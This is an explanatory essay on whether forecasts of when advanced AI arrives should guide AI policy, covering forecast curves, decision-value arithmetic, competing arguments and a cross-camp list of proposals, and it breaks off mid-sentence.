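# Do AI Timeline Forecasts Help or Distract AI Policy?

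## What AI timelines are and why their use in policy is disputed

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. People who work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that steer how companies and states build and use AI, have spent years making and debating these estimates. Many think the estimates should guide policy, because a government that expects machines to outdo its best scientists by 2028 would have different priorities this year than one that expects it in 2060. Others think timelines get too much attention, because most sensible measures are the same whatever the date. Some go further and call the forecasts harmful, because missed dates damage credibility and arguing about dates takes up time that officials could spend on problems AI already causes.

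### The milestones

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, and much of the disagreement comes from leaving that milestone vague. The usual one is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the full range of human cognitive work, but forecasters define it differently. Some require AI that could replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs. Others require AI that matches the top human experts at virtually everything, which is much harder. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions the argument, made in a February 2026 *Nature* article, that existing systems already qualify. Ord sets the bar higher but doubts that anyone will be able to name the year in which AI crosses it. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to walk through even though they won't be able to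 say at which step they entered it.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI capable enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Ord's examples include AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable or doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. He prefers this threshold for planning because most plans need to produce results before it is reached, as the world is likely to be very different afterwards.

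People also disagree about takeoff, the period between AI of about human ability and AI far beyond it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, describes the competing views in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. In the fast view, AI that can do all of AI research improves itself into something vastly superhuman within months, then needs only months, weeks or days to invent technologies that would have taken human scientists centuries. In the so-called slow view, this self-improvement also requires machines to automate the physical side of AI production, so the same change takes years. Many sceptics expect neither kind of takeoff and think automated research would speed science up modestly or just keep it from slowing down.

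Cotra suspects that most of the disagreement over risk is now about how fast the world will change after AGI. Someone can expect AGI in two years and see no emergency, because they think the change afterwards will be slow. She adds that people with the shortest timelines often have a mild version of AGI in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is. An official therefore doesn't learn much from a date for AGI unless the forecaster also says what will follow and how fast.

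In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists other timelines that people conflate: the time until AI has taken over AI research, until the physical world changes, and until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. The last of these is the deadline that matters for legislation, and it may not coincide with any milestone in a published forecast.

### Reading a forecast

Careful forecasters spread probability over many years rather than naming one, and they publish the resulting curve. For example, Ord reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 curve for the arrival of AI that equals or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and other forecasters regard him as a leading voice for short timelines.

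The forecast's mode, or most likely single year, was 2028. Its median was 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. Its 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

The gap between a forecast's most likely year (the mode) and its median confuses many readers. The AI being forecast cannot arrive before today but could arrive many decades from now, so the probability curve rises steeply and then falls off in a long tail, which makes the median later than the peak. Kokotajlo could consistently name 2028 as the most likely year while giving only a 27% chance that AI would arrive by then.

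Ord also divided Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, which gave 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be planning for something Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen.

The same figures show how a forecast changes as time passes. Suppose January 2029 comes and no such AI exists. The forecaster removes the 28% assigned to the period before then and divides the other shares by 0.72 so that they again add up to 100%. The next term's share rises from 35% to about 49%, and the median moves from 2030 to early 2033. The forecaster has learned only that the AI has not arrived yet, but a newspaper could truthfully report both that the median date has slipped and that the odds for the coming term have risen.

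The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the year in the title was close to the authors' mode, or single most likely year, and that Kokotajlo's own median had already moved later by the time of publication. Anyone who took 2027 for a median and compared it with a median published later would overestimate how much the forecast had changed. By January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were complaining in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in news articles about their updates.

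Two people's medians can also hide how much they agree. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a forecast curve for the "Automated Coder". This is AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
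|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts are about two years apart. Their early estimates differ by five months and their late estimates by forty years. All three thought a very early arrival was about equally likely. They disagreed mostly about how long the wait could be if it did not come early.

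The August update also clarifies that its forecasts now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, it was unclear whether they predicted what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed development down. Forecasting the fastest feasible pace is reasonable, but the resulting date applies to a world in which governments do not intervene. An official who reads it as a prediction of the actual future leaves out the effect of their own decisions.

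### How "short" and "long" changed their meaning

Discussions of timelines usually divide people into short and long camps. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, pointed out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that these labels no longer mean what they did. Before ChatGPT, Toner recounts, "short" meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years. Even that was a bold claim, and Toner cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a probability of just over 10% by 2036. The short camp concluded that work on safety research, security and international agreement should begin at once, since it could take decades. The long camp replied that nothing suggested very advanced AI would arrive in the next 30 years or so, and that attention belonged on bias, surveillance and poor working conditions.

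According to Toner, industry leaders and traditional sceptics had converged by 2025 on forecasts of three to twenty years. Sceptics' "long" timelines were now roughly as long as the "short" timelines that alarmed people used to give. This removes the older case for waiting, which assumed there were several decades to prepare.

On Metaculus, a site where the public makes forecasts, the average expected wait for AGI also fell, from about 50 years to about 5 in the space of five years, according to a graph that Ord reproduces. Ord also reports surveys in which Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers who had presented at the main AI conferences when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The expected wait fell by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though the 80% intervals still ranged from years to centuries.

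In a comment under *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, one reader objected that Toner had described a change among people in tech circles. The reader told of a room of computational physicists who laughed when asked whether AI might soon replace them and answered "not in our lifetimes". The anecdote is thin evidence about when AI will be able to do physics, but better evidence about how far the convergence had spread. A politician who consults experts outside AI may well hear "long" used in its older sense.

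### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Prominent people's forecasts from the last months of 2026 are closer together than those of a few years earlier, though they predict somewhat different things. *"It's Soon"* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reported that Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, gave that outcome a provisional 65% probability. Legg has used "Minimal AGI" for an AI agent that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks people can typically do, but not necessarily those that only exceptional people can.

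The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel earlier gave a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as readily as a human in any white-collar role. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil's forecast is still among the later ones. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work used to be 2045. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI in an accelerating loop) produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

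Kokotajlo's estimates moved most sharply. His median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 at the end of 2025, mid-2028 by April 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and November 2027 by August. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Under the same assumption, the update gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026, for nearly the same milestone, implies a chance between 10% and 27%.

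The biggest cause of that jump was a report by METR, whose staff had spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. As Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was possible, and guessed that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research explained about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

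How much one report should change anyone's views is debatable. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The same article reports that the prevailing view, even among people who fear extreme risks, is that these risks are "a few years away, rather than a few months away". Mowshowitz put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought that many who changed their minds in November were responding late to evidence they should have weighed months before.

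The recent record gives some support to the shorter estimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders mostly expected too much, and only slightly. What they promised in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that short timelines are sales talk, but they cover one short period of fast progress and provide little evidence about 2035.

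Part of the remaining spread comes from different definitions. Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation, while Legg's date is for something much more modest. But forecasters also disagree about nearly identical milestones. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters give at least a 35% chance of something similar by a deadline one year earlier.

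### What the quarrel is about

People were debating whether such forecasts should guide policy before these forecasts existed. In 2022 Miles Brundage, then working on policy at OpenAI, suggested that the field might be overrating the importance of timelines, mainly because the right actions hardly change across a reasonable range of dates. Toner's 2025 essay argued that we should act now because even the long timelines have become shorter. In 2026 Ord's *Broad Timelines* asked planners to prepare for the whole range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy replied that most people should still concentrate on the short end. By November Lifland and colleagues were basing a policy directly on a date, arguing that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is extremely urgent to pause or substantially slow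 the most advanced AI development.

This debate involves three claims, and people often defend one with evidence for another. The first is that further research on timelines is worth the money and skilled people it uses. That depends on how much better the forecasts can get and whether a better forecast would change anyone's choice. The second is that policy discussion should centre on dates, with officials settling when AGI will come before they settle what to do. The third is that hearing a forecast moves voters, funders or ministers to act. Experiments, polls and political history are relevant to the third claim, but they do not show whether the next forecasting model is worth building.

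Someone can accept one of these and reject another. Brundage thought that early surveys of AI researchers had been useful because they showed that AGI this century was a serious possibility, but doubted that more surveys would add much. A legislator might write rules that apply once an AI system passes a stated test, without naming a year, and still pay for forecasts to judge how soon the rules must be ready.

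## When a forecast changes the best choice

A forecast matters to a decision if changing it, within a plausible range, would change the best available choice. Much of the argument over timelines is about how often that happens.

The usual measure is the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if you learn something before choosing. To calculate it, you find the best option for each thing you might learn and average the expected results, weighted by how likely each case is. Then you subtract the expected result of the option you would pick today. The value is zero if nothing you could learn would change your pick.

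### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government can afford one of two programmes. Emergency measures, such as strict security rules for AI companies and a crisis team on standby, pay 10 if advanced AI comes early and 4 if it comes late. Slow institution-building, such as training inspectors and negotiating a treaty, pays only 2 if AI comes early, because little of it is ready, and 8 if AI comes late. Call the probability of early arrival p. The expected payoffs are:

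- Emergency measures: 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p
- Institution-building: 2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p

The two are equal when p is one in three. Above that the government should choose emergency measures, and below it institution-building.

Suppose the government starts at 50%, where emergency measures win by 7 to 5. If new research raises the probability to 70%, they win by 8.2 to 3.8, so the government's choice doesn't change. A drop from 40% to 30% is half as large, but it would reverse the decision.

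Now suppose the government starts with a 20% probability of the early case. Institution-building is the better choice, with an expected payoff of 6.8. If the government could learn for certain which case it was in, it would choose emergency measures in the early case and get 10, and institution-building in the late case and get 8. Its expected payoff would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4, so perfect knowledge is worth 8.4 − 6.8 = 1.6.

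Real research provides much less than perfect knowledge, which would be worth 2 to the government at 50%. A study might instead be equally likely to move that government's estimate to 30% or 70%. At 30%, the government would switch away from emergency measures and gain 0.4. Because that happens half the time, the study is worth 0.2, a tenth as much as perfect knowledge. A study that could only move the estimate to 40% or 70% would be worth nothing, because emergency measures are the better choice at both.

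The comparison changes again if someone thinks of a third policy that scores 9 if AI comes early and 7.5 if it comes late. Each score is slightly below the best possible for its case.

| Chance of early arrival | Emergency measures | Institution-building | Third policy | With perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| 33% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
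| 70% | 8.2 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 9.4 |

At a probability of 20%, perfect knowledge is now worth only 0.6 points. The third policy is the best choice for any probability between about 7% and 78%, so nearly every forecast that people argue about leads to the same decision. Adding this policy also raised the expected payoff by one point without any forecasting, which suggests that a ministry with a small research budget might do better to look for such options than to refine its timeline forecasts. The example doesn't show whether AI policy offers options this good in both cases.

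A value of 0.6 could still be large enough to justify paying many forecasters if the units measured how well a whole country fares. A good robust policy lowers the value of forecasting, but forecasting is still worth buying if it costs less than the value that remains.

### Brundage's case against more timeline research

Brundage had worked in AI policy for about a decade, four years of it at OpenAI, when he published *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (Brundage, 2022). He accepted that timelines matter a great deal compared with a random research topic. His target was additional effort, on top of the dozens of person-years, and possibly hundreds or thousands, that he thought capable people had already spent on the question. He gave six reasons, which work as premises for that conclusion:

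1. Timeline research has already delivered much of its value by making AGI a respectable subject. Besides the surveys, people could by 2022 point to a book by the co-author of the leading AI textbook and to official reports that mentioned AGI without dismissing it. What was left was mostly refining definitions, raising confidence and reconciling forecasts.
2. People who still aren't persuaded won't be moved by slightly more and better evidence of the same kind. This matters less than it seems, because policy-making doesn't require a consensus.
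3. Even a forecast that people believe often doesn't help them act.
4. Most of the actions needed are the same across a reasonable range of dates.
5. In his own work he had seen few cases in which more confidence about timelines would have helped much.
6. A community that invests heavily in speculation about dates risks its reputation.

Brundage called the fifth reason hand-wavy and the sixth the weakest. The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth, which amount to the claim that the value of information is low.

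His evidence for the third comes from his time at OpenAI. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at language and image generation, partly because they knew of work under way there and elsewhere. They were right, but he reports that it did not help them prepare very much. Someone still had to examine each system when it arrived, and some of the risks could not have been foreseen. People still had to coordinate across organisations and explain the problem to everyone who had ignored the earlier forecasts. He expected AGI to be similar, with many details that nobody can anticipate and much work that can only be done at the time.

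This testimony is useful because it describes a team that had a good forecast and tried to use it, while most arguments about the value of forecasts are hypothetical. But it is one team's experience, with no comparison to a team that did not see the progress coming. The forecast may have added little because the team was already doing the right things, as with the third policy in the example. Or the team may have had no good options to choose between, in which case the lesson is to create some. Part of the trouble was also that outsiders did not believe the forecasts, which is a reason to want more credible ones.

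To support the fourth reason, Brundage listed work he considered urgent regardless of the timeline: assessing risks more rigorously, improving coordination among AI developers, getting competent people into companies and governments, starting serious regulation, and doing basic safety and policy research. He granted that the right actions might differ between extreme timelines, such as one year and 100 years.

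Several readers thought this applied to broad goals but not to particular decisions. One said that about once a week, a conversation about careers or recruitment ended in "it all depends on AI timelines". For example, policy careers take longer to have an effect than technical ones, so an early date counts against them. A safety researcher said he would scale up the best existing methods if he had 5 years left, look for new concepts if he had 10, and build up the field and mentor others if he had 20. He added that ratios matter more than differences, so whether he has 5 or 10 years matters much more to his choices than whether he has 20 or 25.

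### What would have changed his mind

Brundage also named three kinds of findings that would count against his view. The first was several historical cases in which timeline research led people to change their plans sensibly, in ways that the older evidence for taking AGI seriously could not have justified. The second was realistic examples where different timelines, all within a reasonable range, lead to substantially different policies. The third was evidence that timeline research greatly helps other valuable work or is a good stepping stone towards it.

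Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is a possible case of the first kind. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) estimates that the year's evidence had shortened his timelines by about one year as of July. He had been ambivalent about slowing AI down, and in 2023 he decided against signing a well-known open letter calling for a pause. Now that his timelines are shorter, he argues that it is time to limit dangerous research practices. The general case that AGI was plausible this century had not been enough to convince him of this. Still, this is one commentator's opinion, whereas Brundage asked for several changes of plan, and Wiblin was responding to direct evidence of what AI could do as well as to a forecast date.

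The second test has become easier to pass because the range of plausible timelines has moved. Brundage's example of a reasonable forecast was that AGI would probably arrive this century but probably not in the next few years. A reader who agreed with him wrote that it hardly mattered whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was one third or two thirds. Someone replied by asking about the difference between a 50% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2027. In 2022 that may have looked like a debating point. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues took seriously the prospect that AI would surpass top experts before 2028, while others still expected it to take a decade or more. A one-year timeline, which Brundage had treated as an extreme, was by then within the range that informed people disputed.

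Brundage changed his mind, though on narrow grounds. When he left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent, so if it is urgent, someone has to explain credibly why. His example was COVID, which arrived after many warnings about pandemic preparedness.

That view is about persuasion. It replaces his earlier belief that the job of persuading people with timeline research was largely finished, but it doesn't contradict his claim that the same policies are right across many dates. Brundage can consistently think that a minister should fund a safety institute whether AGI is five or fifteen years away, and that the minister will do so only if told it is five. He put assessing and forecasting AI progress first among the topics he wanted to research next, but warned that policy might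 still move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous.

### Elmore and the fragile plan

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. Her *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) makes a blunter case against timeline talk than Brundage's. She argues that people have known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe is too high and too close, and that this is enough to start acting on. She says a strong plan should work across a wide range of dates, so anyone whose plan is upset by every new forecast needs a better one. She offers a pause as an example, because the reasons for it do not depend on exactly how far AI has advanced since GPT-4.

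Elmore also sees people mistake the median date for a deadline. They abandon projects that would peak in, say, 2029, then spend months looking for something faster, which usually turns out to be worse. They ignore what the original project would have achieved before its peak, and the 50% chance that the median date is too early. She thinks they would have been better off knowing 90% less about the timeline debate.

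The invented example partly supports this. A small update can reverse the government's choice only near the one-in-three mark, where the two programmes are almost equally good. If the government has started emergency measures at 35% and its estimate drops to 30%, continuing them is only 0.4 worse than the alternative. If abandoning a half-finished programme and starting another loses more than that, the government should ignore the update. This matters because forecasts now change often. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project was planning to revise its forecasts every quarter, and reorganising work after each revision would leave little time for the work itself.

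But robustness alone does not make a plan good. A policy that scores 5 whether AI comes early or late is perfectly robust, yet in either case one of the two original programmes scores at least a point higher. Sometimes the best choice really does depend on when AI arrives, and a planner who refuses to consider fragile plans is left with mediocre ones. Elmore also needs to claim that a pause is a good policy whether AI comes early or late, and people who disagree with her about pausing will not accept that.

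### Which decisions depend on the date

A commenter called tlevin wrote the most detailed reply to Elmore, agreeing that people plan too much around a median year but denying that we already know what we need to know. Tlevin proposed forecasting when people will make the most important decisions about building transformative AI, and listed what the timing would affect.

One such choice is political strategy. If the current US administration, or people it governs, will make those decisions, then everyone trying to influence them has to work with that administration, including PauseAI. Another commenter, OscarD, argued that someone planning to specialise in influencing one party should lean further towards the Republicans the more likely they think transformative AI is by January 2029, when the presidential term ends. If it comes later, the Democrats have roughly even odds of holding the presidency.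 A forecast divided by presidential term, as Ord divided Kokotajlo's, suits this decision. The median alone falls in the next president's term and doesn't show the substantial chance that the current president matters most.

Philanthropists also have to decide when to spend. Tlevin thinks several considerations favour waiting, but much less strongly if the key decisions are a few years away. If the people who make those decisions will remember what was said in 2025, public communication becomes more valuable compared with research and training.

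Timelines also bear on whether today's AI resembles the AI that will matter most. If it does, safety research on current models should carry over, but much of it may not if the wait is long enough for a different kind of system to replace them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth answered a version of this point in a 2022 post (johnswentworth, *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*). He agreed that which kind of system takes off first matters a great deal, but thought researchers should study that directly instead of inferring it from a date. In his view, the design that succeeds determines the date rather than the reverse. Another researcher, Adam Jermyn, replied that the date can also affect the design. If humanity lost the ability to make chips, AGI would take much longer, and the delay would give researchers time to find designs that nobody can build today.

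The commenter calebp applied the argument to Elmore's own cause, writing that someone campaigning for a pause should want to know whether alarming incidents will come before society has lost control, what to prepare in advance, and how fast to spend money and people's energy. Others worried that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it would matter most. Elmore answered that trying to time a campaign this way is too clever. She expects a pause movement to gain influence by using the influence it has, and thinks a frightening incident will help mainly if people have already heard of a pause and had time to get used to the idea.

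That answer is an objection to the payoffs, which are the right thing to question. The campaigner has no reason to wait for a better forecast if campaigning early doesn't make later campaigning harder. But if early campaigning uses up goodwill, the date affects the decision to campaign now or wait, even when supporters would want the policy at any date.

People in the thread agreed more than its tone suggests. David Manheim pointed out that a country facing 90% unemployment needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven, although the politics may differ. Neel Nanda thought that decisions depend on whether timelines are 2 years, 5 years, 20 years or much longer, but often not on finer distinctions. Elmore herself called planning an individual career one of the better reasons to think about timelines, and made an exception for *AI 2027*, which she thought did much more than estimate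 a date.

### Odds for the next three years

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes a position between these. He thinks that whether someone's median forecast for AGI is 6 or 15 years away doesn't make a big difference. But he thinks a change from a 20% to a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years should potentially change strategy substantially. He also thinks the chance that very powerful AI arrives under the present US administration is relevant to policy.

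These claims are more compatible than they may seem. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. A median of 6 years then implies a 29% chance within three years, and a median of 15 years implies 13%. If "early" in the invented example means within three years, both figures fall below the threshold of one in three, so the government should build institutions in either case. A rise from 20% to 50% crosses that threshold, and a government that did not change its choice would get 5 points instead of 7.

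Forecasters' actual curves are less regular, and a median can barely move while the near-term odds change a lot. At the start of 2025, for example, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 and about 50% by the start of 2033. By August, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he had lowered the 2029 figure to about 15% but the 2033 figure only to 45%. In April 2026, he nearly doubled the 2029 figure, to a bit below 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

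None of these changes crosses the one-in-three line, so a government with the invented payoffs would have kept building institutions throughout. If the line had been at 20%, the government would have switched twice in about sixteen months. Greenblatt also described his April guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning roughly that they might change if he thought about them again. So he does not yet have a very good estimate of the number he considers most important for strategy. Better evidence about it would therefore be valuable, but will probably be hard to get.

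His position also depends on which other policies are available. If the third policy is an option, raising the forecast from 20% to 50% doesn't change the best choice, because that policy is best at both probabilities. Someone who believes AI governance has a policy this good can agree with Elmore even about the next three years.

In public debate, Greenblatt would mostly leave disagreements over timelines unresolved and argue about takeoff speeds instead, which he thinks matter much more to the case that AI is dangerous. But when there seems to be a large chance of very short timelines, for instance more than 25% within two years, he thinks it is worth trying hard to convince people of that. The November 2026 forecast from Lifland and colleagues is well above that threshold. He acknowledges that people who expect a single breakthrough to cause a very fast takeoff might not reach 25% confidence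 until it was basically too late, so they should argue for preparing now without relying on a date.

Three years is not the right horizon for everyone. Wentworth suggested a more general rule that a timeline matters only if AGI might arrive within a plan's lead time, the time between choosing the plan and its taking effect. He estimated that researchers could turn their best current safety idea into a working system in about 18 months, and that training new researchers takes up to about five years. He concluded that whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away hardly affects what safety researchers should do, even if it greatly affects our chances of survival. Zach Stein-Perlman warned that readers would apply this claim about research to everything, and said that people in policy do find timelines relevant to their decisions.

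For slower projects, the same rule makes much later dates matter. A commenter on Brundage's post observed that a technology that needs 30 years to take effect is less than half as important to someone whose median for AGI is 20 years. An advocate of reprogenetics (here, using genetic technology to raise human intelligence) objected to Greenblatt's view for this reason. Funders had told the advocate several times that AGI was coming too soon for such work to matter. The advocate argued that if they meant AGI had a 90% chance of arriving within 20 years, it would matter a great deal whether the right figure was 90% or 40%.

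As a rough example, suppose a project takes 20 years and is worthless once AGI exists. Lowering the probability of AGI within that time from 90% to 40% raises the project's chance of mattering from 10% to 60%, which makes it six times as valuable. Assuming AGI would make it worthless is a strong assumption, since the work might produce something useful sooner. But the choice to fund it can still depend on a range of dates that Greenblatt and Wentworth would tell most safety researchers to ignore. Brundage conceded something similar in 2022, after Carl Shulman pointed out that the case for very large spending depends on how likely powerful AI is within a given period. Brundage said that if he were rewriting the post, he would probably mention this as a "prominent counterexample" that justified some further timeline research.

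## Which policies depend on the date and which do not

Brundage claims that the right actions are mostly the same whatever the date. One way to test this is to ask people with very different expectations what they would do. In 2025, two groups that the public had come to see as opposites tried this together. One was the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The other was the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to earlier technologies such as electricity. They also expect AI to have profound effects, but slowly, because companies and public bodies need a long time to put a new ability to use.

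### The joint essay

The collaboration began in July 2025 at a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what both sides believed, which Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland helped revise. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

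Much of the agreement depends on how the six authors define "strong AGI": AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as the best humans, and does virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Both sides think AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They disagree about whether it will arrive and come into use within the next decade, but agree that if it did, the results would not be normal at all.

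They wanted to help policymakers pass laws that make sense on any timeline, and they agreed on these proposals:

- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and should publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe to use.
- Independent auditors should evaluate these systems regularly, both during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and outside safety researchers should have legal safe harbours.
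- Governments should employ people with the technical skill to track what AI can do and how it is spreading.
- Today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Governments should watch for a company that is using AI to improve AI very quickly in secret.

The last proposal addresses a change that officials could easily miss. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, 2026), the policy writer Dean Ball says it is entirely possible that automated research will dramatically speed up AI progress while most of the public and most policymakers hardly notice, especially at first. A government that waits for visible effects on the economy would then learn of the speed-up late.

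### Predictions that 2026 overtook

The six also made shared predictions, some of which now look wrong. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level mathematics questions, chosen because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which took an average of three hours of heavy computing each. In *AI #196*, he reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

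Someone could still defend the prediction for independent work in the experimental sciences, since mathematics doesn't need a laboratory and Claude had a human collaborator. But it is hard to believe that the six expected anything like this in 2026.

They had also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. By November 2026, the middle of the range in Kokotajlo and Lifland's joint forecast put the chance of arrival before 2029 at 50% or higher, assuming nobody deliberately slowed AI down.

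Other shared predictions look accurate so far. The six expected people still to be doing most jobs in early 2029, and Hanania finds in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* (2026) that forecasts of rapid improvement came true but the growth and job losses did not follow. The *AI 2027* team also expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo put measured progress at about 65% of their scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

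Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 that a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities improve rapidly. They conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it repeatedly improves its own successors. METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI had considerably sped up Anthropic's research should therefore worry them more than the mathematics does, though they also expected AI research to become gradually more automated.

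None of the six policy proposals depended on the failed predictions, which is some evidence that they are robust. But by November 2026 one side, Lifland and colleagues, was calling for a pause or a substantial slowdown, both of which go well beyond the shared list.

### How much the agreement proves

The authors picked the points and rewrote them until everyone was satisfied. The essay therefore shows that people with opposite expectations can support some of the same policies, but not what share of useful AI policy they could agree on.

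On some policies, the two sides also agree less than it seems. Everyone wants research on alignment, which means training AI to behave in line with our values and expectations. But Narayanan and Kapoor think other methods will provide much of the control over AI, while the *AI 2027* team expects those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Everyone opposes giving today's AI control of critical systems, but according to a footnote, the *AI 2027* team might hand over important decisions later, once someone has rigorously shown that the AI is safe. The essay calls for audits but does not settle whether a failed audit should stop a company from releasing its product.

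Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 405* (2025) that he expected powerful AI soon, probably during the current presidential term, but worried about betting on policies that only make sense if he is right. Until then he had advocated "no regret" actions, which are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2040. His examples were building up third-party testing, monitoring AI's effects on the economy, investing in chip factories and electricity, and improving security at AI companies.

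He then asked whether these would be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not". Short timelines might call for what he termed "regretful actions", which would be costly mistakes if the forecast turned out to be wrong:

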